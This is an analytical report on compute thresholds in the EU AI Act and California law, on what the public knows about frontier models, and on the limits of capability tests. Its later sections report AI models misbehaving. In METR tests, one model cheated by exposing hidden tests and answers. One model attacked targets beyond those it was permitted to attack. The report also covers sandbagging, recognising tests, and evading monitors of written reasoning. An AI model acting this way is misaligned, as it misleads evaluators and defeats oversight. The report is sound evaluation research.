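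The threshold would also move after developers had set their compute budgets, which they do months in advance. Erben and colleagues say a full training run typically takes two to six months. At fivefold annual growth, the threshold would rise about 2.2-fold in half a year. A company planning a run just above the threshold could prepare for duties that no longer applied by the time the run finished, or not prepare, in the hope that a rival would train a larger model first. Leading companies could also time their announcements to shift the threshold.

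Erben and colleagues suggest making the rule more predictable by following the growth trend across frontier models instead of a single run. A regulator could publish a non-binding range it expects for future thresholds. This would help with planning, but a threshold tied to compute growth would still not account for efficiency, the other problem they identify. If Llama 3.1 405B had been the largest run at the time, a rule covering models trained with at least a tenth of its compute would have missed DeepSeek's V3, which reportedly outperformed the Llama model.

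### The dispute over the EU threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep it in line with the state of the art, but sets no deadline. It lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware lets more developers afford 10^25 operations, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to single out the frontier.

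In a paper dated 20 January 2025, the French government urged the Commission to update the threshold and the other criteria by 2 August, when the duties for general-purpose models would start to apply (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). Germany also pushed for a higher threshold. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, the two governments wanted to reduce the burden on local companies. Mistral is the only EU developer on Epoch's list, and Epoch puts its two models there at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so even a modest increase in the threshold would exempt them.

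Commercial interest explains only part of the pressure. Independent experts led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code of practice that covers systemic-risk models. They wrote in July 2025 that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it. They thought the 10^25 threshold might have been right when the Act passed but might soon stop singling out the most advanced models. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs and an AI researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, supported a revision.

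The drafters did not insist on a higher number. They listed other tools the Commission could use:

- a fast and reliable way for developers to contest the presumption;
- thresholds based on something other than compute, including capabilities;
- a public statement that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

Erben and colleagues made a more definite recommendation: raise the threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 would catch too many models, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. They also advised the enforcement authority to review the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how far efficiency has advanced. Permanent expert staff would follow developments between reviews, and there would be an emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs.

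Changing the threshold twice a year would fit awkwardly with EU procedure. A delegated act usually has a three-month objection period, so a new figure could take effect only three months before the next review. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would not work for long either. Erben and colleagues want to cover 10 to 20 models, but Kumar and Manning's median estimate is that 24 models will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2026 and 47 a year later. Withdrawn models would reduce the number that still need attention, but the Commission would probably have to raise the threshold again before 2029.

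The Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025 and, according to Bertuzzi, preferred to keep it separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to a change by April 2026, although he expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months.

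No delegated act appears to have changed the figure since. The official text of Article 51 still gave 10^25 on 27 July 2026. A regulation amending the Act came into force that day, but according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, it mainly gives companies more time to meet the rules on high-risk systems and does not suspend the duties for general-purpose models. In early September, Bertin Martens of the Brussels think tank Bruegel was still calling for a review of the 10^25 threshold, in an interview carried by udn's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*. He expected hundreds of models to pass it within a few years and said it was unclear how the AI Office would supervise them.

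### The case against raising it

A threshold of 10^26 would remove the presumption from 23 of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a figure, leaving only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. Many of the 23 are old, and few people would object to dropping Inflection-2 or the original GPT-4. But they also include GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which was released alongside Opus 4 in May 2025. Opus 4 might also fall below the threshold, since Epoch thinks its total was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

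If Epoch is right about GPT-4.5's total and about GPT-5 having used less compute, a threshold of 10^26 would also have missed GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025. Epoch marks the GPT-4.5 figure as low-precision, so GPT-5's total could still be higher than 10^26. But the purpose of raising the threshold is to concentrate on the frontier, and leaving out one of the models that defined the frontier would be an odd result.

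Efficiency gains make the change larger than it looks. If efficiency triples each year, a model trained in 2026 with just under 10^26 operations could match one that would have taken nearly 2.7 × 10^27 with 2023 methods, over a hundred times Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Extrapolating this far is risky, and the Act's definition compares a model with its contemporaries, so strong abilities by 2023 standards don't put it in the strictest class. But the change would exempt models far more capable than those that existed when the negotiators chose 10^25, which matters to a government worried about what a model can do, whatever its rank.

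Erben and colleagues say that the threshold need not be perfect, because the Commission could still designate a dangerous model below it. But compute alone would no longer require developers of models between 10^25 and 10^26 to notify the Commission, so the Commission would have less information for finding dangerous models in that range.

If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the change would also be awkward to reverse. Kumar and Manning's median projection is that 53 models will be between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026. Restoring the lower threshold would bring all of those still on the market into the strictest class at once.

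Regulators could reduce the workload without giving up notification. Kumar and Manning suggest lighter duties for less risky models and more capacity at the regulator. The code's drafters proposed a quick rebuttal procedure, which would let the Commission release outdated models one by one while developers continued to report new ones at 10^25. But the Commission would have to judge each model's capabilities, and at the forecast rate it could receive dozens of requests a year.

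## What the public knows about models above the thresholds

A developer that expects a model to exceed 10^25 operations has to tell the European Commission, but it does so in confidence. Everyone else depends on what companies announce and what outsiders can estimate or test. The public usually knows that a model exists, and anyone can test it once it is released. But developers seldom disclose how much compute they used, and outsiders can't see the unpublished results of developers' own tests.

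| Question | Who publishes an answer | Where | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model exist? | The developer | Release announcements; in the EU, summaries of training data | Easy for a release, hard for the training run behind it |
| How much compute trained it? | Sometimes the developer, otherwise mostly Epoch AI | Technical reports; Epoch's database | Estimates only, with errors of up to 3-fold or 30-fold |
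| What can it do? | The developer and independent testers | System cards; benchmark results | Possible for released models |
| What else has the developer found? | Nobody | Internal records; confidential reports to regulators | Only by people with special access |

### Which models are in the EU's strictest class

Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models but gives no date for the first list. The Commission does not appear to have published one. In late April 2026, almost nine months after the duty to notify took effect, its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page had instructions for developers to submit notifications through a secure platform but named no models. Its answers to frequently asked questions named none either.

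An entry on a list would not by itself prove that a model was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Most listed models would have been, but the European Commission can also designate models trained with less. The list could also omit strong models below the threshold, because the Commission does not expect their developers to notify it unless it has already designated those models.

A new product name does not always mean a new model in law, because the Commission counts a developer's later versions as part of the original model. The Commission concedes that outsiders may need non-public details about the training to tell whether a release is a new model. This can affect the compliance deadline. If a 2026 release descends from a model that was on the market before August 2025, its developer may have until August 2027 to comply.

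Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data, but it can be hard to find a summary or tell which models it covers. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group, searched for the summaries as the Commission's enforcement powers began and described the results in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It found several only by accident, on pages separate from the model's other documentation. Google had issued single summaries for whole families of models, while Anthropic and Mistral had written separate ones for models in the same family. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the lab could find none for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may not have to publish a second summary if it built Sol from Luna, but outsiders can't tell whether it built Sol that way.

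The lab's count of 20 missing summaries is preliminary and depends on its own reading of which models need one. The lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and others had recently released models. On 29 August 2026, the Commission sent legally binding requests for information to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It also questioned developers about the safety and security of their models, but did not publicly name the companies it asked.

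### What developers disclose about compute

Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 fit in a paragraph, so disclosing training compute takes little work, but most companies that build reasoning models have chosen not to disclose it. Erben and colleagues found that, as of 2025, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. So they based their advice on the EU threshold partly on informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

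The broadest evidence on disclosure comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment of AI companies that began in 2023. "Foundation model" means much the same as general-purpose model. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) approached 23 companies and gave 13 of them a score out of 100. They checked each company's disclosures against a list of indicators, each with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. The indicators cover the resources that went into the model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. Nine of them concern compute, including the hardware, the energy used and how the company allocates its computing power.

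Seven companies wrote reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the researchers used AI agents to search for information and reviewed every item the agents found.

The average score was 40.69, with a wide gap between the top three companies and the rest.

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
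| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that these two companies share no information about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks. Training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about, along with training data and how people use the models after release.

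The most open companies are not the main targets of the thresholds. AI21 Labs, for example, reported in 2024 that it had trained its flagship model with 6 × 10^23 operations, far below the EU's threshold of 10^25. By contrast, xAI was one of the two least transparent companies in the index, which assessed its Grok 3 model, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Grok 3 is the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations, California's threshold.

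Companies that release a model's parameters aren't always open about how they trained it. IBM and AI21 Labs, which released their flagship models openly, had an average transparency score of 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which are also open developers and are more influential, averaged only 30. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than those that didn't, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. The scores provide little evidence that signing the code makes a company more open about compute.

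The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Part of the fall since then may be because the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies, including xAI. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions, although its overall score was still high. Mistral's score fell 37 points in a year, Meta's 29 and OpenAI's 14.

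The rise in 2024, when the researchers first invited companies to submit reports, suggests that companies disclose more when asked. Several disclosed for the first time how many operations and what hardware they had used. Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the exercise, and companies that wrote their own reports did considerably better in 2025. A high score shows that a company has made many disclosures, but nobody has verified them all.

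This edition covers models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, so it can't show what the same companies disclose about their 2026 models.

### How outsiders fill the gap

Epoch AI keeps a free database of more than 3,200 AI systems, and its estimates are the main public source on the compute of closed models. If a developer has not disclosed a model's total training compute, Epoch can apply the hardware formula when it can estimate the inputs. For a study of the training costs of 45 frontier models, Epoch took the type and number of chips and the length of the training run from developers or from credible reports by others. Such an estimate is no more reliable than its least reliable input, and the number of chips may come from a press report if the company does not disclose it.

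Epoch's best estimates have a threefold margin of error and its speculative ones a thirtyfold margin, which can leave it unclear whether a model exceeds a legal threshold. Suppose Epoch estimates that a model used 2 × 10^26 operations. With a threefold margin, the true figure is between 6.7 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^26, so the model is clearly above the EU threshold but may or may not be above California's threshold of 10^26. With a thirtyfold margin, the range is 6.7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^27, and the model could be above or below either threshold. To place a model safely above 10^26, one of Epoch's best estimates has to exceed 3 × 10^26, and a speculative one has to exceed 3 × 10^27. Epoch's figure of about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 is above the lower of these two cutoffs, while its figure of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 is below both.

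No comparable estimate seems to exist for any closed frontier model of 2026. In late 2026, *Our latest work*, Epoch's running list of publications, included several reports on these models' performance, but none that set out to estimate their training compute.

Less formal guesses do circulate. One, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, appears on the forum LessWrong under the title *My picture of the present in AI*. It starts from the assumption that a leading AI company had one to two gigawatts of computing capacity in late 2025 and used about 300 megawatts of it for the training run. That would power around 200,000 H100 chips, which together can perform about 4 × 10^20 operations per second in an 8-bit format. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, so at 40% utilisation the total is

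(4 × 10^20) × 0.4 × (7.9 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Anthropic has confirmed none of these inputs, but even large errors in them would not necessarily change the legal result. If Anthropic had used a 16-bit format, half as many chips and half the utilisation, the total would fall to 1.6 × 10^26, still above every threshold in force. If the run had also been half as long, the total would be 8 × 10^25, below California's threshold. Mythos's training compute therefore probably exceeds 10^26, but the guess is much weaker evidence for the exact figure.

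Outsiders have better information about AI companies than about their models. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. Epoch also estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At the rental price Clark assumed, that would buy about 1.4 × 10^28 operations. A training run that used 1% of them would take 1.4 × 10^26 operations, which is above California's threshold. Anthropic can evidently afford to cross that threshold many times a year, but outsiders can't tell from its spending which of its models did.

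Public information may be enough to identify which companies might be covered, but not to check whether the thresholds work. Without compute totals for the newest closed models, nobody outside the companies can test whether the models with the most training compute are still the most capable.

### What is public about capabilities

Companies usually publish a system card with a frontier model, which describes the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. It contains both measurements, such as the share of a set of coding problems the model solved, and judgements, such as that the model would not give a novice much help in making a biological weapon. A company has to base such a judgement on several tests, combined with assumptions about who might misuse the model and what they already know. Another laboratory could repeat a benchmark and compare the scores, but that would not confirm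 the judgement.

Wan and colleagues found that companies tested their flagship models extensively but often disclosed too little about their methods for outsiders to reproduce the results. Only some companies let outsiders assess their models before release. None adequately disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the tests, and a model trained on the test questions can get a score that overstates its ability.

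Independent measurements partly make up for this. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Epoch also scores models by field. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable led Astra in software engineering, 167 to 164.

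A two-point lead on the index may mean very little. In November, Epoch switched it to a Bayesian method, which Epoch says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. Scores from before and after the change may not match exactly.

The index ranks models, but a regulator may want to know whether a model can do a specific job. That month Epoch also tried six models on real tasks from its own work. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, by then the two highest-ranked models on the index, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The tasks came from one organisation, so the result is weak evidence about other jobs, but it is a reason not to treat the top score as a sign of general competence.

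Epoch has a separate version of the index for cyberattacks. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on it, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The index measures average performance on cyber benchmarks, so a model could lag on it while matching the leaders at a particular kind of attack.

People who use the models also provide evidence about them. Epoch found that 25% of mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. These acknowledgements are useful because they do not come from the developers, but they depend on researchers' honesty and on their own view of what counts as substantial.

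### What developers know and do not publish

Regulators receive some of the information that the public lacks. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice use a confidential platform to send the AI Office their notifications, a safety framework, a report on each systemic-risk model, and reports of serious incidents. California's law does not require large developers to publish the summaries they send to the state about risks from internal use of their models.

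Officials' requests for information give the public an idea of what it doesn't know. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises press reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. Although both companies' incidents had made headlines around the world, the Commission still had to ask how many there had been. It also asked where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessment in response. Another question concerned reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

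An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also describes, argues that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories include three campaigning organisations, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results. They are right to ask for both, because a false compute figure could keep a model out of the strictest class, and a misleading test result could make a model in that class look safe.

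### Models the public cannot use

When a company releases a model to everyone, sceptics can at least try it. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos to selected partners under a programme called Project Glasswing, so others could not use the model to check the company's description of it as its most capable system for coding and for tasks carried out with little supervision.

The public knew that Mythos existed and had Anthropic's account of its abilities. A legal commentary on Mondaq repeats a claim that users without security training had used Mythos to find software vulnerabilities and build working attacks. Anthropic's partners could check such claims against their own experience, but most other people would learn what the partners found only if the partners or Anthropic published it. The information most people had about the model's training compute was a guess posted on LessWrong.

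Restricted access also affects comparisons between open and closed models. Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap covers only closed models it has scores for. If a developer holds back a stronger model and nobody publishes comparable results for it, the real gap is longer than the estimate. The gap can also be longer when a developer blocks certain functions of a released model, because outsiders measure the product with the block in place, while the company's staff may be able to use the model without it.

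The public may not know about models that a company uses only internally, and some of these models could also fall outside the AI Act. The Act covers models placed on the EU market. According to the Commission's FAQ, internal use counts as placing a model on the market at least when the model is essential to a product or service for others in the EU, or when its use affects the rights of people there. The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A company that used a powerful model only to design its next one might argue that this use met neither condition and that the model qualified for the exemption. If the company was right, even a complete list from the Commission would omit the model.

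In California, a company can become a frontier developer before it releases anything, but its transparency report is due only at release, so the public could be unaware of a model that is already subject to the law.

### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos because of the risk of misuse, above all cybercrime. It hoped that delaying wider access would give defenders time to prepare. That is a good reason to limit who can use a model, and to keep the details of a working attack out of a system card. But if open-weight models keep following about half a year behind, the delay will be short. The commentary on Mondaq accepts that such restrictions reduce openness in AI development but suggests that this may be necessary.

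It is unclear how large the danger has been so far. Epoch and Ipsos polled American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced cyber incidents since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. But the polls asked individuals about their own experience, so they could easily miss a serious attack on a company or a government.

Fear of misuse doesn't explain why a company would hide its training compute, because knowing that a model took 2 × 10^26 operations doesn't help an attacker. Security is a poor explanation too, because total compute doesn't reveal where a company stores a model's parameters or how it guards them, which is what might help a thief.

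Competition better explains why companies withhold training compute totals. A rival could learn from the total how much a company was willing to spend on one model and, with benchmark scores, how efficiently it had trained it. But the total would not reveal the training recipe, including the model's size and the amount of data. At roughly six operations per active parameter per token, 10^26 operations could mean 400 billion active parameters and 42 trillion tokens, or 100 billion active parameters and 167 trillion tokens.

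IBM's score of 95 shows that a business can publish nearly everything the index asks for, so it can be cited against companies that call disclosure impossible. It is less persuasive against OpenAI or Google, because IBM sells mainly to other businesses and isn't among the companies best known for frontier models, so it may have less to lose from disclosure. DeepSeek is a more relevant example on compute, since it published detailed training information for models that competed with the best American ones, but it scored poorly on the index as a whole.

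Wan and colleagues leave open when transparency conflicts with other aims and how large its downsides are. They don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where companies disclose least, and they think governments should consider stepping in. For compute, a regulator could do this in a limited way by publishing only the range a model's training compute falls into, such as 10^25 to 10^26 or above 10^26. That would show which thresholds the model exceeds, and rivals would learn less from it than from a good estimate by Epoch.

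## Why test results do not settle what a model can do

Even if companies published each model's training compute and all its test scores, the public would not know what the models can do.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to break into ten test computers and the model breaks into three. Its performance is three out of ten with those instructions, tools and time limit. Its capability is what it can do when competent users try to get the best results from it, which might be eight out of ten. Its propensity is what it tends to do when nobody asks, for example whether it attacks computers outside the test once the assigned ones prove too difficult. The real-world effect is the number of break-ins that happen because the model exists, which also depends on who uses it and how well the targets protect themselves.

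An evaluator observes only a model's performance and has to infer everything else, including its capability and risk. Yet the AI Act's strictest class depends on capability, and California's definition of catastrophic risk depends on deaths, injuries and damage. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another outside study for the Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) warns against treating capability as risk. A highly capable model is not necessarily dangerous, and a model behind the frontier may still tend to help with cyberattacks.

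OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a test of propensity. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. The result is about what Astra tends to do, and is no evidence that it lacks the skill to attack other targets. A rate of zero also has a margin of error. If a model behaves well in each of 100 independent trials, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3%.

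### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model that writes a program to break into a computer has shown that it can write one. A model that fails may still have the ability, because the instructions may have been unclear, it may have lacked a tool or run out of time, or its safety training may have made it refuse. Elicitation is the work of removing such obstacles with better prompts, tools, extra training and more inference compute. A failure shows only that one attempt at elicitation did not succeed.

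This can be written as an inequality. Let P(s) be the model's success rate in set-up s. Then

capability = highest P(s) over all set-ups a competent user might try ≥ highest P(s) over the set-ups tested.

Most evaluations therefore give a lower bound on what a model can do. The bound is valid only if the successes reflect real ability, because a model can also pass a test by guessing, remembering the answer or cheating.

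Tests can also miss an ability by chance. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, runs each task six times. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts will fail all six runs 53% of the time, and one that succeeds in 1% of attempts will fail all six 94% of the time. An attacker who keeps trying could still succeed with either model.

Good elicitation is slow. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a process that usually takes at least one to two weeks per model. Staff first try out tools and settings on a small set of tasks and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the main test and check whether the model had enough room to finish its work. METR skips some releases because it lacks the capacity to test them.

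### One model, two set-ups

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It presents the task, passes on the model's actions and determines what the model can remember between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them.

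ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses. Its Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
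|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize published both sets of results on the same day, so progress over time doesn't explain the difference.
Extra spending doesn't explain it either, because the Provider Adapter was cheaper in every row. At maximum effort, the test cost about $17,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it. With the adapter, Astra did better with its reasoning switched off than it did at any setting with the Standard harness.

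The higher score is closer to Astra's capability, since customers can use the features that produced it, but the Standard score is better for comparing companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra got 62.7%. Astra was still far ahead, but these figures don't show how well Sol would have done with the adapter.

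Every test measures a model together with some harness, which is awkward for a law that classifies models. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to decide from test results whether a model is general-purpose. It accepts that the surrounding software affects performance, but leaves open how far a regulator should take this into account. A regulator that tests only the bare model may underestimate what customers will get, while results from testing a complete product may be out of date as soon as someone writes a better harness.

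### When a model cheats

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The curve can be written as

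p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. It is also an average over tasks of very uneven difficulty for a machine. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

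METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests for its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

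| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates come from the same runs but differ by a factor of more than 20. No scoring rule is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding the hidden answer takes skill that an evaluator worried about cyberattacks would want to know about. Leaving these attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years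 of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research, and that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. Both are reasonable evidence, but neither would help much in judging a model that broke the trend.

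Undetected cheating is worse, because evaluators count it as success. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find it, and several people then review the suspicious runs. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so two careful evaluators could get different cheating rates.

### Tests that have become too easy

A test can measure a model's ability only if the model fails some of the tasks. Otherwise the results show that the model can do the hardest task, but not how much more it can do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, but the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, and the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

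By January 2026, METR (2026) had enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. That narrowed the intervals, but only five tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR relied on estimates rather than measured times for 26 of the 31.

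A test with few tasks is also easier to influence. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that the leading models in 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could improve its score by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to.

Models have also reached or approached the maximum score on other benchmarks. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A regulator would most want to know whether a new model is better than Astra at the attacks ExploitBench covers, but the test can now show only that it is at least as good.

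Evaluators can write harder tests, but these take longer to build and are more difficult to mark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers didn't consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models still have plenty of room to improve on such tasks, but the results depend on the judgement of a few experts.

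### Tests with wrong answers

In 2026, OpenAI audited two popular sets of programming problems, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and found faults in both. In the Verified set, it examined 138 problems that models often failed (27.6% of the set). At least 59.4% of these had automatic checks that rejected correct solutions.

This is about 82 faulty problems in a set of 500, or 16%. If each rejected a correct answer, a programmer who made no mistakes would score about 84%. The true share of faulty problems may be higher, since OpenAI audited only the problems that models often failed. Once the best models score close to 84%, a difference of a few points may depend on which model happens to write its solutions in the form the checks expect.

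The same audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, so they could get them right from memory. Faulty checks can lower a benchmark score and leaked problems can raise it, and nobody can tell from the score alone which effect is larger.

### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

Faults like these can be repaired, but making a test resemble real work is harder. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people, unstated background knowledge and changing goals. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

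The type of work matters even more. METR (2026) reports that time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the model operates a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists the ways METR says its own tasks differ from real ones. The tasks are scored automatically, none involves other agents, and few limit resources or punish mistakes. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam tries to measure the gap. He calculates that horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those for real work inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those for real work inside Google. The comparison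 is rough, because companies choose which work to give their models and don't judge success the way an automatic scorer does. But the gap would be large even if he were wrong by a factor of five.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl note in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that companies sometimes optimise a model for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real use.

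The size of the gap depends on which danger a regulator is concerned about. Tests like METR's should be a better guide to some cyberattacks, where success is as easy to check as it is in the tests, than to a weapons project that depends on laboratory skill, suppliers and months of work by several people.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or suspects, that it is being tested. Test environments often look artificial. The company in the scenario doesn't exist, the files are suspiciously neat, or an opportunity to misbehave is too convenient. A model that notices this may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which hides a bad propensity. It could also hide a capability by doing worse on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging.

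A model that can recognise tests may appear safer than it is. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of real cases, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of 2%. The measured rate will fall further as the model gets better at recognising tests, even if it misbehaves just as often in real use.

Apollo Research and OpenAI saw signs of evaluation awareness increase from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. METR observed a good deal of reasoning about the test environment when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The blogger thezvi quotes both findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and argues that future versions will always know when they are in a test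 unless OpenAI changes course. That is a long extrapolation from two models, but the direction is the same in all these results.

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in real use. To find out whether it does, researchers need to compare its behaviour in the two settings, or change the clues that show it is being tested. They mostly detect recognition by reading what the model writes while it works. A model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, so the measured rate of recognition may be too low.

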